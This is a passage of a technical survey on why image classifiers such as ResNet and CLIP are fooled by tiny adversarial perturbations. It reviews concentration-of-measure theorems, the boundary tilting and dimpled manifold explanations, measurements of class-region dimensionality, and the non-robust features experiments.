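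A perfect classifier has no errors for an attacker to reach, so theorems about errors don't apply to it. Theorems about predictions still apply, because its predictions change wherever the true class changes, but the perturbations they guarantee may also change the input's true class.

Diochnos and colleagues proved a limit on robustness for inputs that are lists of n random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, flipping about 1.17√n bits is enough to turn half of all inputs into ones it gets wrong, and flipping about 2.34√n is enough for 99%. For inputs of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 and 234 flips.

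In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), the same three researchers extended this to every space that has concentration of measure. They write α(b) for the largest share of the space that can lie further than b from a set covering at least half of it. Suppose that a classifier errs on a share μ of inputs, and that α(b) is smaller than μ. The proof has two steps:

1. The points within b of an error make up more than half of the space. If they didn't, the other points would fill at least half, and all but a share α(b) of the space would be within b of them. The errors take up more than α(b), so at least one error would be within b of these other points, which contradicts how they were chosen.
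2. The points near an error now cover more than half of the space, so a further distance b₂ reaches all but a share α(b₂) of it.

In many standard spaces, including spheres and Gaussian data, both distances shrink as 1/√n when a typical input has length 1. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks that find the errors in some of these spaces. But Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether photographs form such a space.

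### Pictures from a smooth generator

One way to bring the theory closer to photographs is to assume a process that produces them. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, suppose that a generator turns a list z of d independent Gaussian numbers into a picture, as many image-generating networks do. Gaussian data have concentration of measure, so a short move in z usually reaches a picture that the classifier labels differently. If the generator is smooth, a short move in z also changes the picture only slightly. Suppose that it stretches distances by at most a factor of L and that no class contains more than half of the pictures. Then the share of pictures whose prediction can change within a distance η is at least

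1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / (2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures so that their average length is about √d. If L is 1, a perturbation 2% as long as a typical picture is therefore enough when d is 10,000, but it has to be 20% as long when d is 100.

They trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. Given that estimate, the theorem implies that for at least a quarter of images, some perturbation of at most 10% of the image's norm changes the prediction. For a large network with standard training, 0.02% was enough to do this, which is 500 times smaller. With adversarial training, it took 0.2%. The 10% limit may well be correct, but it explains very little of why these margins are so small.

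The theorem also applies to human vision, since it holds for any way of dividing pictures into classes. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people need large changes before they see a different object, natural photographs can't come from a smooth generator with a very large d.

### The unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the generator and considered pictures as points in the cube where every colour value lies between 0 and 1. Their theorem needs an upper limit U on how densely a class can fill any part of the cube. U is 1 if the class spreads evenly over the whole cube and larger if it favours some parts. For a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the chance that a random member is misclassified, or has a different prediction within an L2 distance ε, is at least

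1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct as a misprint.) The classifier gives other labels to at least half of the cube, so by concentration of measure only a tiny volume is further than ε from every point with those labels. The fraction of the class's members in that region is at most U times its volume.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 1 − 0.0432/6.283, or 99.3%. The result doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, although the longest diagonal of the cube grows as √n. For a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of length 1 has a root-mean-square change of about 4.6/255 per colour value.

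However, U = 1 describes pictures of pure static, in which every combination of colours is equally likely. If each colour value in a class is limited to half of its range, the class fits into a volume of 2^−3,072, and U is at least 2^3,072, or about e^2,129. The formula is then negative, and so gives no guarantee, until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the distance of about 22.6 between two random points in the cube. In general, if U grows as exp(an) for some constant a, the guarantee starts only when the mean squared change per colour value is about a/π, so it never covers small perturbations, however large n becomes.

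The guarantee is also weak for L-infinity budgets. It has the same form as for L2, so at a budget of 8/255 its lower bound on the probability that an adversarial example exists is negative, and therefore uninformative, even for images of random static. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly match this limit, so a better proof could not strengthen the guarantee much.

Shafahi and colleagues did not think that the number of dimensions was the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible classifier stays equally robust relative to the length of the image vectors. Doubling the width and height of the digits, for example, doubles both that length and the L2 perturbation the classifier can withstand. Networks with standard training nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which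 Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the training. The robustness of adversarially trained networks changed roughly in line with the theorem.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 input values, with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10's classes are more varied and so have a smaller U, but they can't measure U for real pictures.

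### When classes occupy tiny volumes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale pictures to a length of at most 1 and use L2 perturbations. If some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ at a budget of ε, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its members inside a volume of at most

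C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. Such a class is called localised. (Pal and colleagues say "concentrated", which invites confusion with concentration of measure.)

The proof concerns the members of a class that no perturbation can push out of their region. These members must all lie deeper than ε inside the region, so a robust class has to fit into that inner part. In high dimensions, the inner part contains almost none of the region's volume. Removing an outer layer of thickness 0.01 from a ball of radius 1 leaves 97% of its volume in three dimensions, but only 0.99^3,072, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion, in 3,072 dimensions.

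Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny volume. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has at least a fraction 1 − δ of its members in its own small set, and at most a fraction γ within 2ε of another class's set. Then some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ − γ. It assigns each class the points within ε of that class's set, except where these regions overlap.

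They give an example on a sphere, where one class is concentrated around a pole and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The first class's distance from the pole is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. A boundary at distance 0.1 separates the classes perfectly, and a perturbation budget of 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across it, in any number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem does not limit robustness here because the density at the pole is infinite.

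None of this contradicts the earlier theorems, which assume that the data are spread out. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists under their conditions, but they don't show that training would find it or that photographs meet those conditions. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several attempts to use a dataset to estimate the maximum robustness any classifier could achieve on it.

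### The same pictures at several resolutions

Comparing MNIST with ImageNet can't isolate the effect of dimension, because the pictures differ in content as well as size. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced the same high-resolution pictures to several sizes. They used the pictures of vegetable seeds described earlier, 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures, to be classified by which of ten generators had made them.

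They first estimated how localised the classes are by drawing the smallest box around each one, aligned with the directions in which its pictures vary most, and writing the box's volume as exp(−λn). A larger λ means a more localised class. When the picture size increased from 32 by 32 to 96 by 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the artificial pictures. For a λ of 0.80, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee until the mean squared change is about 0.25, but real attacks needed 0.0001 or less in most cases.

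The values of λ are uncertain. A box in n dimensions needs more than n pictures, so the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred or a few thousand originals. These copies may miss much of the variety in a class, which would make the box too small. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to apply to these attacks.

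Robust classifiers were harder to find at high resolution, although more localised classes might have made them easier to find. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained four architectures: ResNet-50, the smaller MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetV2, and CLIP with an added classifier. Each had either standard training, adversarial training, or one of two defences that clean the picture first, by JPEG compression or by removing noise. With four resolutions and three datasets, this made 192 networks. The table gives the root-mean-square change, in steps of 1/255, that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly, with the L2 length of the same perturbation in brackets.

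| Resolution | Input values | Seeds | Food | AI generators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 6.6 (2.9) | 4.5 (2.0) | 2.2 (0.9) |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 2.6 (2.2) | 3.1 (2.7) | 1.6 (1.4) |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 2.2 (3.8) | 2.4 (4.1) | 0.6 (1.1) |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 1.7 (4.6) | 1.9 (5.2) | 0.5 (1.3) |

Attacks became easier in the sense that each colour value had to change less. For food and AI generators, this was true of every combination of architecture and defence when the highest resolution was compared with the lowest. The L2 margins of the most robust networks mostly grew, but more slowly than the pictures, whose length as vectors grew 6.25-fold. The change per value fell by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.7. It would have fallen by a factor of 6.25 if the L2 margin had stayed the same, as the cube theorem suggests for static, and not at all if the networks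 had behaved like the best classifier for enlarged digits.

Two details of the experiment complicate the comparison. CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so its encoder always receives the same number of values. The change needed to fool it still fell as pictures got larger, so the size of the network's input can't be the whole cause, although a larger picture does give the attacker more values to adjust before the resizing. The attack used in adversarial training took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If these were L2 lengths, the perturbations could be no longer than 2, so the attack would be weaker relative to a larger picture. That limit can't explain the trend in networks with standard training.

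### Choosing the wrong class

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer has a smaller region to aim for. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. If the classifier assigns at least a share V of the cube to every class, reaching a chosen class takes an extra L2 distance of at most about

√( ln(1/V) / π ).

For V = 1/1,000, this is about 1.5 in any number of dimensions, so it becomes negligible compared with the length of a large picture. Like the original, the theorem assumes spread-out classes, so it doesn't strictly apply to photographs either.

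In the experiments, however, the perturbation only had to be about 1.5 to 2 times as long for an average target class, and up to 2.5 times as long for the hardest. The average ratio fell from 1.95 at the lowest resolution to 1.5 at the highest for seeds, and from 1.9 to 1.6 for food. For AI generators, it fell at first but was slightly higher at the highest resolution than at the lowest. Perturbations could move images from every original class to every target class.

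### Why resolution matters

The attacks behave somewhat as the theorems predict, even though the data violate the theorems' main assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the structure of the pictures or the networks. Random initial weights that make a network very sensitive to its inputs would produce a similar trend, because their effect also adds up over more inputs in a larger picture. Higher resolution also adds fine detail, which a network may use to tell classes apart. The trend was strongest for AI generators, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on weaker cues there.

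The number of dimensions doesn't determine the margin. Adversarial training made the perturbation needed to fool a ResNet-50 almost six times as large on 400 by 400 pixel pictures of food, while the number of input values stayed at 480,000.

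## The view that the boundary runs close to the data surface

Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and edges tend to continue. Researchers call the region on or near which natural images lie the data manifold, or data surface. It may curve like a sheet of paper in a room, but from any point on it only a few directions run along it, and all the others lead away. As a rough measure of how few, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 216 directions out of 3,072 account for 95% of the variation among CIFAR-10 pictures.

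A classifier's accuracy on natural images depends only on where its decision boundary crosses the data surface. Elsewhere the boundary can slant, or run alongside the surface at a tiny distance, without adding errors. According to several explanations of small margins, this is what happens.

### Boundary tilting

The simplest version concerns linear classifiers. Suppose that a classifier has two inputs, a and b, that one class lies at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and that the sign of the score a + tb determines the answer. The data never vary in b, so the scores are 1 and −1 whatever the value of t, and accuracy is always perfect. But the L2 margin is

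1 / √(1 + t²),

which is 1 when t = 0, 0.71 when t = 1 and about 0.1 when t = 10. In the last case, the shortest way from (1, 0) to the boundary is (−0.01, −0.1), almost entirely in the direction that the data don't use.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this boundary tilting and show that it reduces accuracy very little, even when the data vary slightly in the extra direction. In one example, the data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Turning the weight vector from 9° to 81° away from the first direction, towards the second, changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers but reduces a typical point's distance from the boundary to about a sixth of its original value.

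Tanay and Griffin offer tilting as an alternative to the idea that having many input values is enough to make a classifier fragile. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then at 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took L2 perturbations of 4.6 and 31, respectively. Although the larger digits had 51 times as many pixels, the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases. This shows that extra input values need not make a classifier easier to fool, though the result doesn't hold for every classifier, since Shafahi and colleagues later found that neural networks did become easier to fool on enlarged digits.

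They also constructed two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker therefore has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person could no longer tell the class either.

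Tilting appeared when Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of these pictures with pure noise and kept the labels. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. When they required it to classify every training picture correctly, it found a direction that separated even the noise pictures. This direction was at 87° to the line between the two class averages, and the average picture was only about 5% as far from the boundary as it would have been without the tilt. The perturbations became faint and fine-grained, like those that fool deep networks. When Tanay and Griffin allowed some training errors, the angle was only 3°.

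The same thing happened with 3s and 7s as Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation. The angle grew from 4° to 83°, and the error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate angle. They suggest that adversarial examples in deep networks come from a nonlinear form of tilting caused by overfitting, and that suitable regularisation might remove them.

They did not test this on deep networks, and one of their results shows how hard the remedy might be to apply. Before training another classifier on the digits, they rescaled the data so that every direction had the same variance. They chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, and the classifier misclassified only 1.5% of new digits. But a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter its answer, because the rescaling had hugely magnified directions in which the original pictures hardly varied.

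In the experiments without rescaling, the weights tilted towards directions of low variance but never towards directions of zero variance, where tilting doesn't improve a support vector machine's objective. Overfitting therefore can't explain the value of t in the two-point example.

### Weights that training leaves alone

One possible explanation is that t had that value before training began. The slope of the loss with respect to t is proportional to b, which is zero for every training point, so gradient-based training never changes t.

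Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units. They assume that the data lie on a flat subspace of the d-dimensional input space, that ℓ dimensions are perpendicular to it, and that training adjusts only the first layer. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of training inputs. These inputs have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so that part of the weights stays exactly as the random initialisation left it. If k units are active at a given input, the gradient of the score perpendicular to the subspace almost always has an L2 norm of at least

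√( kℓ / (2md) ).

If the 216 main directions of CIFAR-10 contained all of its variation and half the units were active, the gradient would have a length of at least 0.48. A score of 2 would then fall to zero within a distance of about 4, if the slope stayed constant. The eight-layer CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein attacked had boundaries at a mean distance of 0.21, so leftover weights in a network this simple would put the boundary many times farther away than that. The comparison is rough, and real networks have more layers.

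Melamed and colleagues also prove that a crossing exists, since a steep slope alone doesn't guarantee that a boundary is near. The same direction works for every input on the subspace, and only the required length varies. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which for the CIFAR-10 figures allows at most eight hidden units. They describe this restriction on network size as a limitation of their technique.

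The theory also suggests two remedies. Dividing the initial weights by ten divides the leftover slope by ten. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those that the data don't affect. If each step removes 0.005% of a weight, 100,000 steps leave less than 1% of it.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks, using random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted PGD and for PGD perpendicular to the data subspace, but hardly changed the distance within the subspace. This is good evidence that the size of the initial weights affects the distance to the boundary, because the researchers changed nothing else.

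It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. The remaining 5% of the variation in CIFAR-10 is spread over 2,856 directions, so training can adjust the weights there too. Image networks are also usually trained with penalties on large weights, which haven't made them robust. Melamed and colleagues leave curved data surfaces as an open problem.

The frequency experiments of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also suggest that leftover weights are a minor cause. If leftover weights were the main reason for small margins, boundaries should be close in directions in which the training data don't vary, but removing the high frequencies from the training pictures moved the boundaries farther away in those directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that networks place boundaries close to the data in directions that help distinguish the classes and hardly respond to changes in other directions.

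### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, give training a more active role in placing the boundary. Their example is a flat sheet of data in the middle of a cube, with red and blue clusters arranged like the squares of a chessboard. In their experiment, the boundary became a second sheet lying almost flat against the data, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between the clusters as one might expect.

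They describe two phases of training:

1. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves towards the data surface. Wherever it passes above the surface, for example, training pushes it down at the clusters on the wrong side and leaves it alone at the others.
2. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends gently around the training examples until each is on the correct side.

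The bends, or dimples, in the boundary can be shallow if the score changes quickly in the direction perpendicular to the data surface. With a slope of 20, a boundary 0.1 away is enough for a score of 2. With a slope of 2, the boundary would have to be 1 away, and it would have to turn much more sharply between neighbouring clusters of opposite classes. On this account, steep slopes make the training task easier but also make the margins small.

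The model could also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy. Training on perturbed pictures deepens the dimples, so the boundary has to bend more sharply and may miss small clusters. Once the dimples are deep enough, the shortest path across the boundary runs partly along the data surface. Shamir and colleagues think this is why perturbations that fool robust networks often look somewhat like the target class.

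They observed both phases in small networks trained on a line of points in two dimensions and on a plane of points in three. Boundaries in high dimensions can't be drawn, so for CIFAR-10 they measured the mean distance from test pictures to the boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. This fits the model but supports it only weakly, because the distance was already small before training. An average distance also doesn't show the boundary's shape, so a steep boundary that had tilted towards the data could produce the same curve.

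### Do perturbations leave the surface?

All these explanations predict that adversarial perturbations mostly point away from the data surface. Shamir and colleagues tested this with autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the picture. Changing each number slightly shows which directions run along the surface near a given picture. They then ran L2 PGD without restrictions, only along the surface, and only perpendicular to it.

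The perpendicular attack needed perturbations 1% to 3% longer than the free attack. The attack along the surface needed much longer ones and made visible changes, such as shortening an aeroplane's wings to make it look like a bird. But the surface has few dimensions, so an attack confined to it would need longer perturbations even if the network were equally sensitive in all directions. If the boundary is flat and the shortest route to it points in a random direction, confining the attack to k of n dimensions multiplies the distance to the boundary by about √(n/k). The table compares this with the measured increase.

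| Data | Dimensions of the surface | Measured increase | Increase for a random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 (planes and cars) | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet (goldfish and white sharks) | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Only the CIFAR-10 network was harder to fool along the surface than this comparison predicts. For MNIST, the surface directions were more useful to the attacker than average. Shamir and colleagues also measured the angles of ordinary PGD perturbations and found the same pattern. They suggest that MNIST is different because even a linear classifier can do well on it. The perturbations leave the surface mainly because nearly all directions lead off it.

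The autoencoders also modelled the surface only crudely. On average, a picture lay farther from the modelled surface than the free attack moved it. Shamir and colleagues report a mean L2 distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 picture and its reconstruction, while the attack moved pictures by about 0.3. The mean squared error they report implies a reconstruction distance closer to 0.55, which is still larger than the perturbation.

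Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) avoided this problem in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* by generating pictures from a known surface. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and moved, slanted, scaled and rotated them at random. They then attacked the pictures with PGD and searched for the point on the surface nearest to each adversarial example. The nearest point was almost always the original picture, so the perturbation had left the surface at nearly a right angle. But the letters varied in so few ways that a random perturbation of a 784-pixel picture would usually leave the surface at nearly a right angle too.

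Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples on the surface itself by changing a letter's position, slant, size or rotation instead of its pixels. They found some, but these were much harder to find. The true surface is unknown for handwritten characters and clothing, so there they used a network that generates pictures, and found changes such as removing an 8's tail or a pullover's collar. Gilmer and colleagues had also found errors on their spheres with an attack that never left the data surface. Salvatore and colleagues cite Stutz and colleagues' findings as a reason why departures from the surface can't be the full explanation.

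Other measurements suggest that training does affect how closely gradients align with the data surface. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports that the gradients of image classifiers align with the surface significantly better than chance. The alignment gets worse as standard training fits the labels more closely, while adversarial training with L2 perturbations improves it. This fits the idea that standard training steepens the score in directions away from the surface, though not enough for those directions to dominate completely.

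*GeoDetect* (2026) finds a similar effect in CLIP's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which CLIP turns pictures. It reports that the embeddings of adversarial pictures have more of their length in directions that ordinary pictures rarely use. A perturbation can change the embedding in this way without moving the picture unusually far from the data surface in pixel space, so the result doesn't establish where the perturbed pictures themselves lie.

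### How many dimensions a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked at the inputs that a network assigns to each class, wherever in the space they lie. They started from pictures of random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. Using up to a million such inputs per class, they estimated how many dimensions the class's region spans with the participation ratio,

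(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance of the inputs in the i-th direction. If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is n. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1.

| Network | Input values | Region for one class | Natural pictures of one class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
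| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second method, based on distances between neighbouring points, gave about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 pictures and at least 500 for the network's regions. For CLIP, the researchers looked for pictures that closely matched a caption. The region for a string of meaningless letters had about as many dimensions as the region for a real caption.

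Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions fills so much of the space that every picture is close to it. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. More robust networks tended to have regions with fewer dimensions, down to an average of about 250. Random points were also farther from a class's region in these networks. In the most robust networks, a few classes had regions of only about 80 to 140 dimensions, and some of the inputs the search found there looked like horses, dogs or deer. In most other cases, the inputs looked like noise. Robust ImageNet networks showed a similar trend.

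To show how dimension could affect distance, they modelled a region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. With D = 3,072, they find that the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one of full dimension.

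These are squared distances, so the distance itself falls from about 22 to about 7. No perturbation within the usual limit of 8/255 is longer than 1.74, and the mean distance to the boundary in Croce and Hein's network was 0.21. With the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose, the approximate formula gives a squared distance of 11 at full dimension, or a distance of 3.3, which is also longer than 1.74. In the model, a region's dimension can therefore bring it closer to a random point, but this doesn't account for margins as small as those of real networks.

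The correlation across the 18 networks is also weak evidence that the number of dimensions causes fragility, partly because of how the researchers collected the inputs. A fragile network becomes confident after only a slight change to a noise picture, so the inputs collected for it are still mostly noise. Pure noise has equal variance in every direction, and for N random pictures with D values each, the participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). For a million pictures, this is about 3,063 at the size of CIFAR-10 and 131,000 at the size of ImageNet, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues measured for networks with standard training. For a robust network, the search has to change the noise much more, which leaves less of the original variance. The measured dimension would therefore tend to fall as robustness rises, even if dimension had no effect on robustness.

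The comparison with natural images has a similar weakness. People still recognise a cat when a photograph has faint noise in every pixel, so the set of pictures that people call "cat" also extends in all 3,072 dimensions, if only slightly in most of them. If a classifier has a positive margin around a picture, its region there contains a small ball and is therefore full-dimensional too. Wide margins depend on how far the regions extend in each direction and where they lie, which a count of dimensions doesn't capture.

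An earlier measurement suggested the opposite. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through a picture of one class and searched only within them for inputs that the network confidently assigns to another class. Two flat sets in a space of 3,072 dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least 3,072. So if a slice needs 20 dimensions to reach a class's region, that region has an effective dimension of about 3,052.

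In a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, every class region had an effective dimension above 3,000. Fort and colleagues found higher dimensions in networks that were wider or had more training data, and lower ones in networks trained on random labels. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were also more robust to random noise and to a standard set of 15 kinds of image corruption. However, averaging the outputs of several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

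These results make it hard to treat high dimension as harmful in itself. They don't contradict the 2026 correlation outright, since the two studies measured dimension differently and resistance to noise differs from resistance to attacks. Neither study varied the dimension of a network's regions while keeping the rest of its training the same, so neither can separate the effect of dimension from that of adversarial training, more data or a wider network.

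## The view that data contain predictive patterns of tiny size

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns too faint for people to see that predict the correct label, on new pictures as well as on the training set. Explanations based on the data surface mostly assume instead that a classifier is fragile in directions that carry little information about the class. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns any pattern that helps, whether it is a dog's ears or an imperceptible texture. On this view, the classifier is right to use the faint patterns, and its margins are small because those patterns are small. A slight perturbation can erase one or replace it with the pattern of another class.

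### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. They rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, their definitions are:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ.
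- It is robustly useful if the average of min y·f(x + δ) is at least some positive number γ, where the minimum runs over every perturbation δ within the budget.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful and the second average is negative, so that an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

Suppose a pattern has a strength of 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. After rescaling, its usefulness is 0.71. An attacker who can change the strength by 0.03 lowers this to −1.41, so the pattern is a non-robust feature. A pattern a hundred times as strong, with a hundred times as much noise, is equally useful, but the same attack lowers its usefulness only to 0.69. Standard training responds to usefulness, which doesn't depend on a pattern's size, so nothing in it favors the stronger pattern.

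### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a simple model in which a classifier needs non-robust features to be highly accurate. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

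If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, one weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. Averaging k of them keeps the mean at 0.03y but reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/√k. The sign of the average is therefore right with probability Φ(0.03·√k), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y.

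| Weak features averaged | Accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.06 in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| 2,500 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack, since a shift of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1. The most accurate classifier combines all the features and is right on 99.95% of ordinary inputs but only about 0.6% of shifted ones.

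The classifier that averages all the weak features is linear, and its L-infinity margin is the size of the average, typically 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about thousands of aligned changes works only if the score is small compared with the attacker's total effect. In this model the score is small because each input value in the data carries so little evidence.

No other way of combining the features would avoid the problem. A shifted input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. These ordinary inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It can therefore classify at most a fifth of the matching shifted inputs correctly, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. This trade-off between accuracy and robustness may not apply to photographs.

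Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training makes a linear classifier rely on the strong feature, which gives it 95% accuracy under any budget below 1. They saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers for MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored features whose correlation was below a threshold. Standard training also produced a robust classifier when the researchers gave it only the well-correlated features. As they added weaker ones, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

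### Training on pictures stripped of non-robust features

If non-robust features cause small margins, removing them from the training pictures should widen the margins without any change to the training method. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they recorded the outputs of the network's last layer before the class scores. They took another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps so that it produced nearly the same outputs. They gave the result the first picture's label. Features that didn't affect these outputs came mostly from the random picture, so they no longer predicted the label.

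A new network then had standard training on these pictures. As a control, the researchers built a second set in the same way, but with an ordinary network as the filter. They tested every network on unmodified pictures and under L2 attacks:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
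| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, pictures filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, pictures filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the pictures thus moved the boundary away from many test inputs, and the control shows that the rebuilding procedure alone does not do this. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network's architecture differed from the filter's, so the pictures did not simply encode the filter's weights.

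The improvement is limited, however. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with L-infinity attacks. Filtering raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% at a budget of 3/255, but robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found limited robustness using AutoAttack.

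To find the reason, Crawford and colleagues used the newly trained network as a filter in turn. The pictures it produced looked much more like those from an ordinary network than those from a robust one. They conclude that the new network had learned non-robust features from pictures that were supposed to have been stripped of them. A robust feature such as an ear may consist of many fragile details, and standard training can pick out those details. If so, the original filter did not fully remove the non-robust features, and the experiment can't show how wide the margins would be without them.

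### Training on relabelled pictures

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which only non-robust features should be of use. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class and use PGD to find a perturbation, with an L2 length of at most 0.5, that moves the network's answer towards that class.
3. Label the perturbed picture with the target class. A dog that the network now calls a cat gets the label "cat", though a person still sees a dog.
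4. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

A person who studied the relabelled pictures would learn nothing useful from them, but the new network did much better than chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. It should not have done so if the perturbations exploited only accidents of the first network. The researchers also used a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes.

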